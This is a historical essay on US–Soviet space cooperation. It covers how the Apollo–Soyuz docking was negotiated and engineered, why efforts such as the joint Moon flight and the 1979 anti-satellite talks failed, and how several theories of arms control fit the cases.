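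Two of the Americans most involved disagreed at the time about how far Soviet scientists stood apart from politics. Dryden believed that Blagonravov belonged to a relatively liberal group of scientists whom the Soviet leadership was allowing to see what they could achieve, though he thought politicians might shut the effort down. Frutkin doubted that scientists stood apart from politics, and thought that under pressure of national need they behaved much like other patriotic citizens. The record supports Frutkin on whether cooperation happened, since no Soviet scientist is known to have obtained cooperation that the leadership had not already permitted.

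Scientists had more influence over the content of the cooperation and how soon it could start. Participants at the Vermont meeting had discussed weather and communications satellites before either leader put them in a letter. When NASA's new administrator, Thomas Paine, wanted to try again in the spring of 1969, he could write to Blagonravov, and the docking project grew out of contacts between their two institutions. After the governments restored formal cooperation in 1987, they created five new working groups. According to Reichhardt's *U.S.-Soviet Space Talks Open*, the life scientists met first, agreed to update the textbook from the 1970s, and confirmed that American experiments would fly on a Soviet biological satellite due for launch the following month.

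## What made the Apollo–Soyuz docking possible?

On 17 July 1975 an American Apollo spacecraft docked with a Soviet Soyuz in Earth orbit, and over the next two days the crews visited each other's cabins. The flight went ahead because both governments wanted a visible sign of better relations and the engineers found a way to join the spacecraft without sharing the full design of either. They limited the joint equipment to a docking mechanism, an airlock and some radios. Even so, each side learned far more about the other's hardware than it had through the 1962 data exchange.

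Most of the detail comes from *The Partnership*, for which Edward and Linda Ezell sat in on the joint meetings in Houston. The book mainly covers the American side because Soviet officials politely declined to discuss history with the Ezells.

### Why both sides wanted a flight

The July 1969 landing had settled the Moon race, so neither country could lose it by cooperating. NASA was also running short of money, and by September 1970 it had cancelled three Moon landings, which left it with spare Apollo spacecraft. A joint flight would fill part of the gap between the last crew of its Skylab station, due in 1973, and the first flight of the reusable Space Shuttle years later. Christopher Kraft, who later ran NASA's Houston centre, thought it was good for morale and kept the flight team working. According to Astronomy's *50 years since the ‘Handshake in Space’*, President Nixon hoped it would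 help thaw the Cold War. The flight probably appealed to Moscow because it would present the Soviet Union as an equal partner soon after its defeat in the Moon race.

According to RussianSpaceWeb, the docking's official purpose was to show that one country's spacecraft could rescue the other's crew. NASA had already found that this would rarely work. In August 1970 Leroy Roberts, a planner at its headquarters, compared the two spacecraft. A Soyuz could hardly bring home three Americans unless it flew up empty. It also could not leave Earth orbit, whereas most Apollo flights went to the Moon, and Apollo 13 had shown that April that an accident could happen far from Earth. An Apollo could reach a stranded Soyuz, but only if Moscow supplied its flight plans well in advance and NASA kept a rocket and spacecraft ready. That standby Apollo could rescue American crews too, so the Soyuz would not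 be needed. Roberts thought a common docking system would be more useful on future space stations, but rescue was a humane aim that both governments could defend in public.

### From Star City to the Moscow summit

In October 1970 Robert Gilruth, director of the Houston centre, took four colleagues and an interpreter to Moscow. American diplomats and intelligence officers had warned them that the Soviets would talk at length and then "break our hearts" by refusing to cooperate. But on the first morning their hosts drove them to Star City, the cosmonaut training centre, and let them lie in the couches of a Soyuz simulator. Glynn Lunney, a flight director who became the American technical head of the project, noticed how few switches and displays it had.

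The talks were at first about future spacecraft, which neither side could describe in detail. In January 1971 George Low, NASA's acting head, suggested to Mstislav Keldysh, president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, that they adapt existing spacecraft. The engineers first planned to dock an Apollo with a Soviet Salyut space station. At a meeting in Moscow that ended in December, they agreed that a flight in 1975 looked feasible.

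Low returned to Moscow in April 1972, and the Soviet side replaced the Salyut with a Soyuz. He told Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, that the project was ready for the summit in May. But *The Partnership* recounts that the State Department only began to settle the wording of the agreement with Moscow in the week before the summit. On 20 May the Soviet government sent back a much longer text, which included the agreements that NASA and the Academy had already made. Low revised it with State Department staff and removed a section on communications satellites, because private companies ran that business in the United States and NASA could not negotiate for them. He approved the last changes by telephone three days later.

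Nixon and Kosygin signed the agreement on 24 May. It covered weather research, study of the Earth's environment, exploration of the Moon and planets, and space biology, and set the first docking for 1975. The summit gave political authority to a plan the two agencies had already largely worked out.

According to *The Partnership*, the fixed date helped the project succeed because neither country could easily stall for political reasons, whereas the talks on limiting strategic arms (SALT) had no deadline. The comparison is weak, because SALT produced its first agreements two days after the space agreement, and because the engineers had an easier task. Both teams wanted the same docking to work, while each side in the arms talks wanted the other to give up more. The space project itself provides better evidence that a date helps. The Americans repeatedly tried to discuss later missions, which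 had no date, and Konstantin Bushuyev, the Soviet technical director, kept replying that he did not have enough staff to plan those and prepare for 1975.

### A docking ring with no passive half

In most earlier docking systems, a rod on one spacecraft, called a probe, slid into a cone on the other, called a drogue. Two spacecraft with probes could not dock with each other. On Apollo, the crew had to remove the docking gear from the tunnel before anyone could pass through. Soyuz had no tunnel, so crews changed ships by spacewalk.

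Caldwell Johnson, a designer in Houston, favoured a ring that was the same on both spacecraft. NASA had passed over an early version of the idea in 1963, when it chose the probe and drogue for Apollo, and it turned down another in 1967 because its existing gear worked well enough. An international flight gave it a new advantage, since neither country would have to build the receiving half for the other's probe. Engineers call such gear androgynous. It worked in these steps:

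1. The active spacecraft extended its ring, while the other kept its own pulled back.
2. Sloping guides on the two rings slid between each other and brought them into line.
3. Small latches caught, and shock absorbers behind the active ring took up the remaining motion.
4. A motor drew the ring in and pulled the spacecraft together.
5. Stronger latches clamped the two rims into an airtight joint, with an open passage through the middle.

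Either spacecraft could take the active role in docking. Apollo took it on 17 July, and two days later the crews separated the spacecraft and docked again with the Soyuz mechanism active.

In late 1971 Johnson went to Moscow with a film of a working model that had four guides and eight hydraulic shock absorbers. Vladimir Syromyatnikov, the Soviet docking specialist, had designed a version with three guides and six electromechanical absorbers. Each side chose its number of absorbers to suit their most likely fault. The Americans wanted more absorbers to share the load if a hydraulic one leaked and collapsed, while the Soviets wanted fewer pairs because any electromechanical pair might jam.

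They chose the Soviet layout because, as Johnson reported, the Soviet side had already invested a lot in its design and the Americans had little to lose. The small capture latches followed the Houston design, while the ring and the stronger latches followed the Soviet one, which had already flown. Each country could build its own kind of shock absorber, as long as docking forces stayed within an agreed limit.

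This last decision shows how the project limited disclosure. The two sides had to agree exactly on every surface that would touch, but not on the machinery behind it. Before the trip, Houston had told NASA headquarters that the flight would need "a measure of trust" and that the Americans would have to accept incomplete knowledge of Soviet equipment. In the spring of 1972, engineers from both countries put the shared dimensions on four sheets of drawings. *The Partnership* reports that William Creasy, one of the Americans, joked that the sheets must break the drafting rules of both countries and probably several others. The drawings later became part of a numbered document on how the spacecraft connected. They went through five updates, but the basic work needed only small changes.

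Joint working groups prepared the other documents, which covered the mission plan, guidance, docking, communications and life support. They specified details such as where to put the docking lights and targets, how fast the two craft could be moving at contact, and what radio equipment each would carry.

### Two kinds of air

Apollo's cabin contained pure oxygen at a pressure of 258 millimetres of mercury, about a third of that at sea level. Soyuz had a mixture of nitrogen and oxygen at about 760 millimetres, like ordinary air. A cosmonaut who moved straight into Apollo would have risked decompression sickness, in which nitrogen dissolved in the body forms bubbles as the pressure falls. Breathing pure oxygen beforehand would have reduced the risk, but it would have taken up much of the two days.

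The spacecraft could not simply share one atmosphere. According to *The Partnership*, Apollo could not operate above a cabin pressure of 325 millimetres of mercury, and the risk of fire limited oxygen to 40 per cent of the air in Soyuz. At those limits, the oxygen pressure in a shared cabin would have been 130 millimetres, compared with about 160 in air at sea level.

NASA's answer was the docking module, an airlock that Apollo carried into orbit and kept attached to its nose. Early plans made it about 2.5 metres long and 1.42 metres across inside, enough room for two people in spacesuits. A crew member going to Soyuz entered it from Apollo, closed the hatch behind him, raised the pressure and then opened the hatch on the Soyuz side. The module also held most of the extra equipment for the flight, including a radio on the Soviet frequency, so the designers could leave the Apollo spacecraft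 largely unchanged.

In October 1972 the Soviet side offered to lower the pressure in Soyuz while the two craft were docked. Air at sea level contains about 600 millimetres of nitrogen, more than twice Apollo's total pressure of 258. Soyuz 16 lowered its pressure to 510 millimetres in a rehearsal in December 1974. At that pressure the nitrogen falls to an estimated 300 to 350, much closer to Apollo's total, if the oxygen stays at or above its sea-level amount and below the fire limit. Soyuz 16 began lowering its pressure less than seven hours after launch, which gave the crew's bodies time to lose nitrogen before the planned docking. The lower pressure removed the need to breathe pure oxygen for long periods.

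The two sides had to disclose more about their spacecraft to share air than to join the docking rings. The Americans did not understand until the October meeting that Soyuz carried no pressurised gas and made its oxygen from potassium superoxide. The Soviet side then agreed to develop an emergency supply of pressurised gas, as NASA had suggested.

### What each side let the other see

Access to people was the first problem. At the meeting in late 1971, Kraft asked for telephone calls every week or two between the technical directors. Boris Petrov, who led the Soviet delegation, objected to the cost and said he could not discuss the matter without his telephone specialists. Gilruth replied that without the calls the Americans might as well pack up and go home, and Petrov agreed to try them.

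The calls did not prevent every surprise. According to *The Partnership*, the Americans learned almost by accident in 1972, during a discussion of which craft should launch first, that the Soviets planned to have a second Soyuz ready. In early 1974, about 18 months before the flight, NASA's team still did not fully understand how the Soyuz control system worked. The astronauts asked for a briefing at Star City that June and got one.

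Soviet officials gradually opened their sites. In October 1973 they showed Low's party the control centre at Kaliningrad, near Moscow. Pete Frank, one of the Americans, wrote that a high wall and guards surrounded the complex, but inside, their hosts offered to open any door along the corridors. Petrov promised that American specialists could also visit the launch site at Baikonur when necessary. Soviet officials flew astronauts in and out of Baikonur at night, despite knowing that American satellites had photographed the site in detail, according to Time's *APOLLO-COI-03*. In May 1975 Low rode to the launch pad in the van that normally carried cosmonauts.

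American openness caused trouble as well. Before the rehearsal flight of Soyuz 16, the Soviets offered to give NASA the launch date and orbit five days ahead so that American stations could track the flight, but then added the condition that NASA keep the information from the press until launch. NASA refused because its own stations would be taking part and it did not want to hide that from reporters. A Soviet official telephoned Houston about three hours after the launch, and the tracking went ahead.

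### Was Soyuz safe enough?

On 30 June 1971 the three cosmonauts of Soyuz 11 died when their cabin lost its air during their return to Earth. They had no pressure suits. Soviet engineers then removed the third seat, added connections for suits and replaced valves. Low's group inspected the changes in a simulator at Star City in 1973.

Another Soviet flight failed in August 1974, when Soyuz 15 could not dock with a space station and landed after two days. The day after the launch, Bushuyev told Lunney by telephone that the flight was testing an automatic docking system that the joint mission would not use. Senator William Proxmire, a Democrat from Wisconsin and the project's most persistent critic in Congress, asked for a full safety review. On 5 April 1975 a rocket failed during a crewed launch, and the escape system brought the two cosmonauts down alive. NASA replied that the joint flight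 would use rockets from an updated group that had already flown ten times.

Proxmire tried again in July 1975, when two other cosmonauts were already in orbit aboard a Salyut. He released testimony in which Carl Duckett of the CIA doubted that Soviet controllers could handle two missions at once. NASA answered that the Soviets would use separate control centres and teams. It calculated that the two missions would be in contact with the same ground station only twice, for about half a minute and a minute and a half. Proxmire also cited CIA data that the Soyuz docking system had failed almost half the time. This was a fair summary of the Soviet record, but much of it came from automatic dockings, and Apollo's pilots would do the final steering in the joint flight.

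Test flights gave NASA better grounds for confidence in the Soyuz than Soviet assurances alone. Two uncrewed flights tested the modified spacecraft in 1974, and Soyuz 16 rehearsed the Soviet half of the mission with a crew. The most dangerous moment of the joint mission came on the American side, when toxic thruster fumes entered Apollo's cabin during its descent on 24 July. The three astronauts needed hospital treatment.

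### "A costly space circus"

Houston's early estimates ran from $267 million to $280 million for a flight with one of its newest Apollo craft, which had a bay for instruments to survey the Earth. In February 1972 NASA's leaders limited the American share to $250 million. They chose an older spacecraft without the bay and set aside $10 million for experiments.

Newspaper critics called the flight "a costly space circus", and others compared it to a recent sale of American wheat to the Soviet Union, which many Americans considered a bad bargain. Robert Hotz, editor of *Aviation Week*, called the decision "foolish and feckless" and thought the money should have gone to something with a better return, such as another Skylab. He was right that the flight produced little science, since experiments received only 4 per cent of the budget. But a second Skylab was not available for the same money,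 and NASA had abandoned that idea in 1971 because it would have drained funds from the Shuttle.

The other main charge was that the United States was giving away technology. Kraft answered that nobody could build an Apollo by reading a book or visiting a factory. The radio transceiver that NASA lent the Soviets was a model that the Shuttle would replace, and the Soviets lacked the factories to make its components. Kraft thought the most they could have learned was how NASA managed large projects, and he doubted that they could apply it. He had helped to run the project and had reason to defend it, but the CIA data that Proxmire released also listed American management methods as the main Soviet gain, along with some flow of technology. The Americans gained as much docking technology as they gave, because the joint mechanism was based on a Soviet design.

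The CIA warned more strongly about later flights. Apollo was about to be retired, so its secrets were losing value, but a joint mission with the Shuttle would bring Soviet engineers close to current American technology.

### What came after the handshake

NASA wanted to dock the Shuttle with a Salyut station. When the 1972 agreement was signed, NASA's administrator, James Fletcher, called Apollo–Soyuz only a first step and hoped that joint flights would save both countries from duplicating work, as AmericaSpace's *Partners in Space* (2015) recounts. Relations began to cool within months of the flight, when the Soviet Union and Cuba intervened in Angola, but in May 1977 the two sides still agreed that a Shuttle should visit a Salyut. According to *Apollo-Soyuz II (1974)* (2023), NASA announced in September 1978 that the talks had ended pending a government review, and after the Soviet invasion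 of Afghanistan in December 1979 it followed the State Department's advice to stop planning joint crewed flights. The 1972 agreement lapsed in 1982.

Nixon and Kosygin signed the Apollo–Soyuz agreement at the summit that produced the first limits on strategic arms, when relations were better than they had been for years. Once relations worsened, the next mission never flew, although the engineers had shown that they could work together. This history weakens a common reading of the mission, that it proved rivals can cooperate in space "even during the depths of Cold War confrontation". Roger Cochetti, a former satellite company executive, makes that argument in The Hill's *Another Cold War, another space race* (2023) and recommends a similar flight with China.

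The hardware and some of the friendships lasted longer. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Syromyatnikov updated his docking mechanism, and in June 1995 the Shuttle Atlantis used it to dock with the Russian station Mir. Thomas Stafford, who had commanded Apollo in 1975, led an American panel that reviewed the safety of the Shuttle–Mir flights. The Office of Technology Assessment's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Space* (1995) described such projects as unimaginable only a few years earlier and attributed the change to the new political relationship. Apollo–Soyuz had left a tested design and people on both sides who knew how the other side worked, though it did not bring about that relationship. Shuttles used descendants of the 1975 mechanism to dock with the International Space Station until 2011, and China's Shenzhou spacecraft carry a similar one.

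## Why did other attempts fail, and which conditions mattered?

In 1961, Kennedy offered the Soviet Union a joint flight to the Moon, but nothing came of it. The two countries also failed to agree on anti-satellite weapons in 1979, and neither joined that year's Moon Agreement. In 1982 the United States let its bilateral space agreement with the Soviet Union lapse, and since 2011 American law has kept NASA from working directly with China. Taken with the successes, these failures suggest that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union ever gave up a military advantage it badly wanted. But they did not always agree even when cooperation required little sacrifice, and several such arrangements collapsed when relations worsened.

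### A joint flight to the Moon

On 25 May 1961 Kennedy asked Congress to back a Moon landing by the end of the decade. The same day, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *How the U.S. and the Soviet Union Made Unsuccessful Attempts to Collaborate* (2025), he told advisers to give Moscow several options for how closely to cooperate. Less than two weeks later, in Vienna, he proposed to Khrushchev that they make the landing a joint project. Khrushchev reportedly refused, then said "Why not?", then made disarmament a condition. He had little reason to accept, because Gagarin had orbited the Earth less than two months earlier and the Soviet Union would have been sharing its lead. Soviet engineers would also have had to show Americans rockets closely related to their country's missiles.

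Kennedy repeated the offer publicly at the United Nations on 20 September 1963. The Space Review notes that Congress and the public had been putting more pressure on the Moon programme since early 1962, and a shared project might have eased that pressure. Cross concludes that Kennedy wanted better relations, and cites a RAND report of the time that cast doubt on money or the deadline as his main motive. The timing supports her conclusion, because the test ban was six weeks old and Gromyko had offered the ban on orbital bombs the day before.

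American officials had ideas for a joint landing but no plan. Some discussed putting an American spacecraft on a Soviet booster. Wiesner suggested that the Americans carry out the landing while the Soviets provided uncrewed flights and supplies. NASA wanted to start smaller by exchanging detailed data from past crewed flights. On 26 October Khrushchev said his country had no intention of racing to the Moon. The State Department believed him, but Korolev was lobbying hard for a Soviet landing and won official backing within a year.

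It is hard to tell how close the two sides came to a joint lunar mission. Cross writes that Khrushchev accepted the idea in principle and that the heads of the two space agencies signed an agreement to that effect. That does not fit the State Department analysis she quotes, which concluded that Khrushchev could answer a vague offer vaguely, "without undertaking negotiations or obligations". The best evidence that they came close is from Khrushchev's son Sergei. In *Soviets Planned to Accept JFK's Joint Lunar Mission Offer*, Sietzen (1997) reports Sergei's recollection that his father decided in early November 1963 to accept. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the two agreed that a joint project would save money and protect Soviet prestige. This account relies on one man's memory after 34 years, and Kennedy was assassinated within weeks of the supposed decision.

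Congress was hostile to a joint Moon landing. DPLA's *The Beginnings of Cooperation* explains that most Americans firmly believed their country would reach the Moon first. In December 1963 Congress barred NASA from spending money on a joint crewed landing with any other country unless Congress consented. Johnson (1963), in *Statement by the President Upon Signing the Independent Offices Appropriation Act*, objected that the clause might raise doubts about American willingness to cooperate, but said it would have no practical effect because there was "no chance" of a joint landing during the rest of that fiscal year. The clause showed Moscow that a president could not promise the money on his own, even though it did not stop a project.

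### The anti-satellite talks

The Soviet Union tested its interceptor satellite between 1968 and 1971 and again between 1976 and 1978. The United States had retired its own anti-satellite missiles in 1975. In March 1977 President Jimmy Carter said he had suggested to Moscow that both countries give up the chance to destroy observation satellites. That same month the Pentagon said it was speeding up its military space programmes.

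Some of Carter's advisers saw the American weapon as a way to get an agreement. Defense Secretary Harold Brown wanted to keep open the option of flight tests in 1981, as he wrote in *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Brown to the President's Assistant* (1978). National security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski agreed in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* (1978) that Carter should lift his restriction on testing in space. He thought that showing a firm intent to build a high-performance weapon would make the Soviets more likely to accept American proposals.

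Delegations met in Helsinki in June 1978, in Bern in early 1979 and in Vienna from April to June 1979. Wilson (1979) reported in the *Washington Post* that the Soviet Union had gone almost a year without a test by the time the Vienna talks began. In March 1979, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance told Carter that an initial agreement might be ready for the June summit with Brezhnev if Moscow accepted a one-year ban on tests (*Memorandum From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter*).

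Vance also said Moscow feared that Washington might claim protection for a nominally American satellite that China was really using. He suggested protecting any satellite that either country had launched, as long as that country still shared in its use. He said Moscow also wanted to exclude satellites it considered "hostile" or "illegal", such as those that broadcast television directly into other countries.

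The exception for "hostile acts" became the hardest issue. The Soviet delegation wanted each country to keep the right to damage, destroy or divert a satellite that was being used against it. *Telegram From the Embassy in Austria* (1979), by the head of the American delegation, Robert Buchheim, records a long argument about this on 4 May. The Soviet negotiator, Khlestov, pointed out that the draft banned every effective way of stopping a satellite. He argued that if a satellite suddenly did something harmful, a country might have minutes or hours to respond, while withdrawing from the agreement would take weeks or months.

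Buchheim answered that the ban covered attacks on satellites and left each country free to defeat a satellite's mission by other means. When Khlestov asked for an example, Buchheim told him to ask his own specialists. Jamming a satellite's radio signals was one obvious method, but discussing such methods could have revealed what the United States could do. Buchheim's colleague General Bradburn added that the exception would leave each side as free as it would be with no agreement. Buchheim could not take seriously a threat that might suddenly devour "the whole city of Cleveland with one bite", because the Americans would see the Soviet Union building it.

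The Americans had the stronger argument. The country that felt threatened would have decided for itself what counted as hostile, so the exception could have excused almost any attack. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1979), Vance told the Soviet ambassador, Dobrynin, on 17 May that the exception would make the agreement "hollow". He offered instead to reaffirm the UN Charter's right of self-defence and to arrange prompt consultations and a right of withdrawal. The two delegations had already begun a joint draft, so they were still making progress a month before the summit.

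The historian Chris Tudda mentions two further obstacles in the State Department's *Preface* to its records of the talks. The negotiators struggled to define anti-satellite capability, and Moscow insisted that any agreement cover the American Space Shuttle. The Shuttle could retrieve satellites from orbit, so in principle it could have removed a Soviet one. Moscow also did not acknowledge its own anti-satellite weapon during the talks, which made it hard for Soviet leaders to claim credit for giving it up.

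The last round ended on 15 June 1979, three days before Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II. The two sides agreed that either could ask to resume, but the talks never resumed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December. They had already stopped without a text six months before the invasion, and *ASAT Arms Control*, a chapter by the Office of Technology Assessment (1985), gives a better explanation for their failure. The United States regarded the Soviet weapon as operational, but had not yet flown its own, which was potentially more capable. A short pause in testing would have restrained the Soviets while the Americans continued their laboratory work, but an indefinite ban might have left the United States permanently behind.

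The positions reversed once the American programme advanced. In August 1981, four months after the Shuttle Columbia first flew, the Soviet Union proposed a treaty against weapons in orbit. In *Gromyko Proposes Treaty on Space Weapon*, William Stearman (1981) told White House colleagues that Columbia's performance might have prompted the proposal. This draft would have let both countries keep their existing anti-satellite weapons. A second Soviet draft, in 1983, would have required both countries to destroy those weapons and forbidden military use of crewed spacecraft, although the Shuttle launched some of the satellites that checked arms agreements. President Reagan's administration refused to negotiate on either draft. Its March 1984 report to Congress cited the difficulty of verification and the need for an American anti-satellite weapon.

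The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued in *Space Weapons the Key to 'Assured Survival'* (1984) that anti-satellite weapons were small and easy to hide or disguise. It warned that a ban would prevent missile defence, because a system that can hit missiles in space can also hit satellites. The foundation wanted both kinds of weapon, but it was right about the overlap. *ASAT Arms Control* also found no clear line between the two technologies. A country could therefore break an anti-satellite ban while claiming to work on something else. Bombs in orbit did not raise this problem, because nobody had a civilian reason to put a nuclear warhead there.

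### The Moon Agreement

The General Assembly adopted the Moon Agreement in December 1979, after almost a decade of talks. Article 11 makes the Moon and its natural resources "the common heritage of mankind". It commits the parties to set up an international regime to govern mining when it is about to become feasible, and to share the benefits fairly, with special regard for developing countries. The Outer Space Treaty had called exploration "the province of all mankind" and left the ownership of lunar rock unsettled.

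The United States joined the consensus that adopted the text. But the L5 Society, which campaigned for settlements in space, lobbied the Senate against it, arguing that American companies would not invest if an international body controlled the proceeds. The Soviet Union had long opposed the phrase "common heritage". Neither country signed. The agreement took effect in 1984 among a handful of states and still has fewer than 20 parties, none of which has launched its own astronauts.

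The Moon Agreement asked the two governments to limit a possible future industry whose value nobody knew, and its negotiators had replaced vague words with more exact ones. Verification was not the obstacle, because the agreement opens every vehicle and station on the Moon to visits from other parties, without the requirement of reciprocity that had troubled the negotiators of 1966. No military plan was at stake either.

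### Two cut-offs made in Washington

The 1972 agreement on cooperation in space ran for five years at a time, and the two governments renewed it in 1977 (Green, *Space Cooperation Agreement renewed*). Reagan let it expire in May 1982 as part of his sanctions over Poland. The expiry date made this easy, because he did not have to break or denounce anything. By contrast, the Outer Space Treaty has no end date, and a country must give a year's public notice before leaving.

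In 1984 Congress passed a resolution recommending cooperation in space as an alternative to an arms race, but only after removing most of the language about the arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a new agreement in 1987.

China has had no comparable agreement with NASA. In April 2011 Congress passed a spending act that barred NASA from using its funds to cooperate bilaterally with China or any Chinese-owned company unless a later law specifically allowed it. Congress added the clause at the urging of Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican who chaired the House subcommittee that funded NASA, and has renewed it in later spending acts. Newer versions permit an activity if NASA, after consulting the FBI, certifies to Congress that it carries no risk of passing on sensitive technology and will not involve officials directly implicated in human rights abuses.

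Officials have applied the clause unevenly. In 2013 NASA staff turned Chinese scientists away from a conference in California on planets around other stars. American astronomers threatened a boycott, Wolf himself wrote that the law did not bar individuals, and NASA reversed the decision. Ten years later NASA certified that researchers it funded could apply to study the rock that China's Chang'e 5 probe brought back from the Moon. Chinese astronauts have never visited the International Space Station, and China now has its own station.

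Supporters of the 2011 clause feared that cooperation would help China's missile programme and reward its government for repression. The first fear is reasonable for cooperation on rockets but weak for lunar geology or astronomy, where exchanging samples and published data reveals little about missiles. The clause restricted work that scientists wanted to do, unlike the 1963 clause on Moon landings.

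### The cases side by side

The table rates seven attempts that succeeded and seven that failed. "Yes" means the condition favoured agreement. In the military value column, it means neither country would have given up or handed over much military advantage. The ratings are judgements based on what the two governments knew and did, and another reader could reasonably disagree with several of them.

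| Attempt | Little military value at stake | Shared harm | Each could watch the other | Shared scientific community | Face-saving form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Succeeded** | | | | | |
| Data exchange, 1962 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Limited Test Ban, 1963 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, 1963 and 1967 | Yes | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Rescue, liability and registration conventions, 1968–75 | Yes | No | Partly | No | Yes |
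| Promise not to interfere with monitoring satellites, 1972 | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Space agreement and Apollo–Soyuz, 1972–75 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Joint biology flights, from 1975 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| **Failed** | | | | | |
| Ban on underground tests, 1958–63 | No | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| First approach on bombs in orbit, October 1962 | Yes | No | Partly | No | Partly |
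| Joint Moon flight, 1961 and 1963 | No | No | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Anti-satellite talks, 1978–79 | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Moon Agreement, 1979 | Yes | No | Partly | No | No |
| Renewal of the space agreement, 1982 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| NASA's work with China, from 2011 | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| **Score of the successes, out of 7** | 6 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6½ |
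| **Score of the failures, out of 7** | 3½ | ½ | 5 | 3 | 1½ |

The scores count "Yes" as one and "Partly" as a half. Low military value looks close to necessary, because no success has a "No" for it and three failures do. It doesn't look sufficient, because three other failures have a "Yes".

Face-saving form shows the widest gap, 6½ against 1½, but it is also the condition most likely to mislead. Diplomats write face-saving wording after their leaders have decided to agree, so good wording may be a result of the decision rather than a cause. The two rows on bombs in orbit have the same first four ratings, yet Gromyko refused the ban in 1962 and offered it in 1963, after relations had improved. None of the five conditions covers the general state of relations, although it determined when this ban became possible and when the 1972 agreement ended. Relations mattered less for quiet work, such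 as the biology flights, than for anything that needed a president's signature.

Being able to watch the rival hardly distinguishes successes from failures overall, partly because a partner in a joint project can always see whether the other side turns up. It matters more for limits on weapons. Of the six such attempts in the table, only the test ban and the promise not to interfere with satellites are marked "Yes" for this condition, and both succeeded. Most successes did not involve shared harm. All the joint research that produced results had a shared scientific community, but the underground test ban and the 1982 renewal failed despite having one.

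Relative position mattered as well as military value. McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, compared a failure, a success and a case that began well and then collapsed, all from nuclear diplomacy between 1955 and 1966. He found that cooperation lasts when leaders think neither side will gain relative to the other, when they look far ahead, and when cheating is hard to hide. The space record fits his finding about relative gain. The Soviet Union would not share its lead in 1961, the United States feared a permanent handicap in 1979, and the two countries flew together after the Moon race was over.

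### Four explanations tested

Cross describes the realists, scholars who hold that states seek more power than their rivals, whom they distrust. One sceptical conclusion is that **states ban only what they do not want**. The ban on bombs in orbit fits this view, since American analysts had already judged the weapon nearly useless. The ABM Treaty of 1972 is a counterexample, because both countries were building missile defences when they agreed to limit them to two sites each.

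A sceptic can reply that neither government wanted those missile defences very much, and the United States did dismantle its only site in 1976. But the theory that states only give up weapons they do not value can be tested only with evidence from before the agreement, such as budgets and intelligence estimates. If we treat every agreement as proof that the parties did not want the weapon, no evidence could count against the theory. Both sides must also place a low value on the weapon. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) treats the 1972 convention against biological weapons as a warning. The convention had no formal inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly went on developing such weapons until defectors exposed the programme.

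James Clay Moltz, a political scientist, argues in *The Politics of Space Security* (2008) that countries learn restraint in fragile environments. Explosions and debris in orbit endanger the country that causes them, and he argues that the two governments learned this from experience. Starfish Prime is his best case, because the explosion damaged American satellites and a ban on such tests followed within 13 months.

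Anti-satellite tests fit Moltz's explanation poorly. The Soviet Union was still exploding interceptors in orbit long after 1962, and in September 1985 the United States destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile. In 2007 China broke up an old weather satellite, leaving more than 3,000 pieces of trackable debris. Moltz's defenders could answer that the lesson takes time, and in 2022 the United States did promise to stop destructive anti-satellite missile tests. Russia and China voted against a UN resolution asking every country to do the same. Governments learned faster from radiation, which spread around the Earth within hours, than from debris, which damages satellites years later and often hits someone else's.

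**Expert communities spread ideas**, according to Emanuel Adler's *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992). He describes how American strategists and scientists worked out the theory of arms control in the late 1950s, took jobs in Kennedy's administration, and passed their ideas to Soviet colleagues through meetings such as Pugwash. The ABM Treaty fits his account. In June 1967 Premier Kosygin rejected McNamara's argument that missile defences would drive both countries to build more missiles, but five years later his government signed the treaty, which was based on that argument.

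Adler's theory is less able to explain the failure to ban underground tests. Scientists from both countries agreed on much of the monitoring, but their governments could not agree on the number of inspections. Ideas can change what a government believes about a weapon, but they did not make Khrushchev willing to let foreigners see how weak his forces were.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, helps explain that refusal. It argues that **monitoring that reveals enough to catch cheating may reveal too much**. A deal is possible only if each country can allow enough monitoring to expose serious cheating without endangering its own security. Inspectors hunting for underground tests might have learned where Soviet missiles were and how few there were, so the Soviet Union could not safely allow enough monitoring. A ban on bombs in orbit needed little monitoring,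 because the United States needed only to notice a large fleet.

The argument also fits a case McDonnell examines from before the space age. In July 1955 Eisenhower proposed Open Skies, under which each country would let the other's aircraft photograph its territory. The Soviet Union rejected it within two weeks. McDonnell advises negotiators to make monitoring intrusive enough to catch cheating in time, but not so intrusive that it becomes intelligence collection. Wasil and colleagues add that the United States turned down a proposed way to verify the biological weapons convention because it worried about exposing proprietary information.

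The anti-satellite talks fit Coe and Vaynman's argument badly. Secrecy played some part, since the Pentagon worried about verification and Buchheim would not name other ways to defeat a satellite. But the delegations spent their time in Vienna arguing about whose satellites to protect and when a country could attack one. They reached a joint draft without settling how to inspect anything. The two countries' unequal weapons explain more of the failure than secrecy does.

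### How far to trust the comparison

The fourteen rows are not all independent tests. Two concern the same proposal on bombs in orbit, one year apart, and two concern the 1972 space agreement, at its signing and its end. All but one involve the same two governments. The rows also omit proposals that officials never made because they expected a refusal, so the real rate of failure must be higher than half.

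Hindsight also affects the ratings. Some rest on what officials wrote at the time, such as the 1962 American intelligence estimate on orbital weapons, but others are easier to give once the outcome is known. If Khrushchev had accepted the joint Moon flight, historians would probably describe the offer as a generous way for both countries to escape an expensive race, and the last column would read "Yes".

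The conditions also tend to occur together. A bomb in orbit had little value unless a country launched dozens, which would have been easy to notice. The same fact about orbits therefore explains both ratings, so this case cannot show which condition persuaded Kennedy's advisers. Attacks on satellites offer the closest thing to a controlled comparison. In 1972 the two countries promised not to interfere with each other's monitoring satellites, and in 1979 they failed to ban the weapons that could destroy them. Both deals would have protected valuable targets, but a country knows when someone disables its satellite, while it may never find an interceptor in a warehouse.

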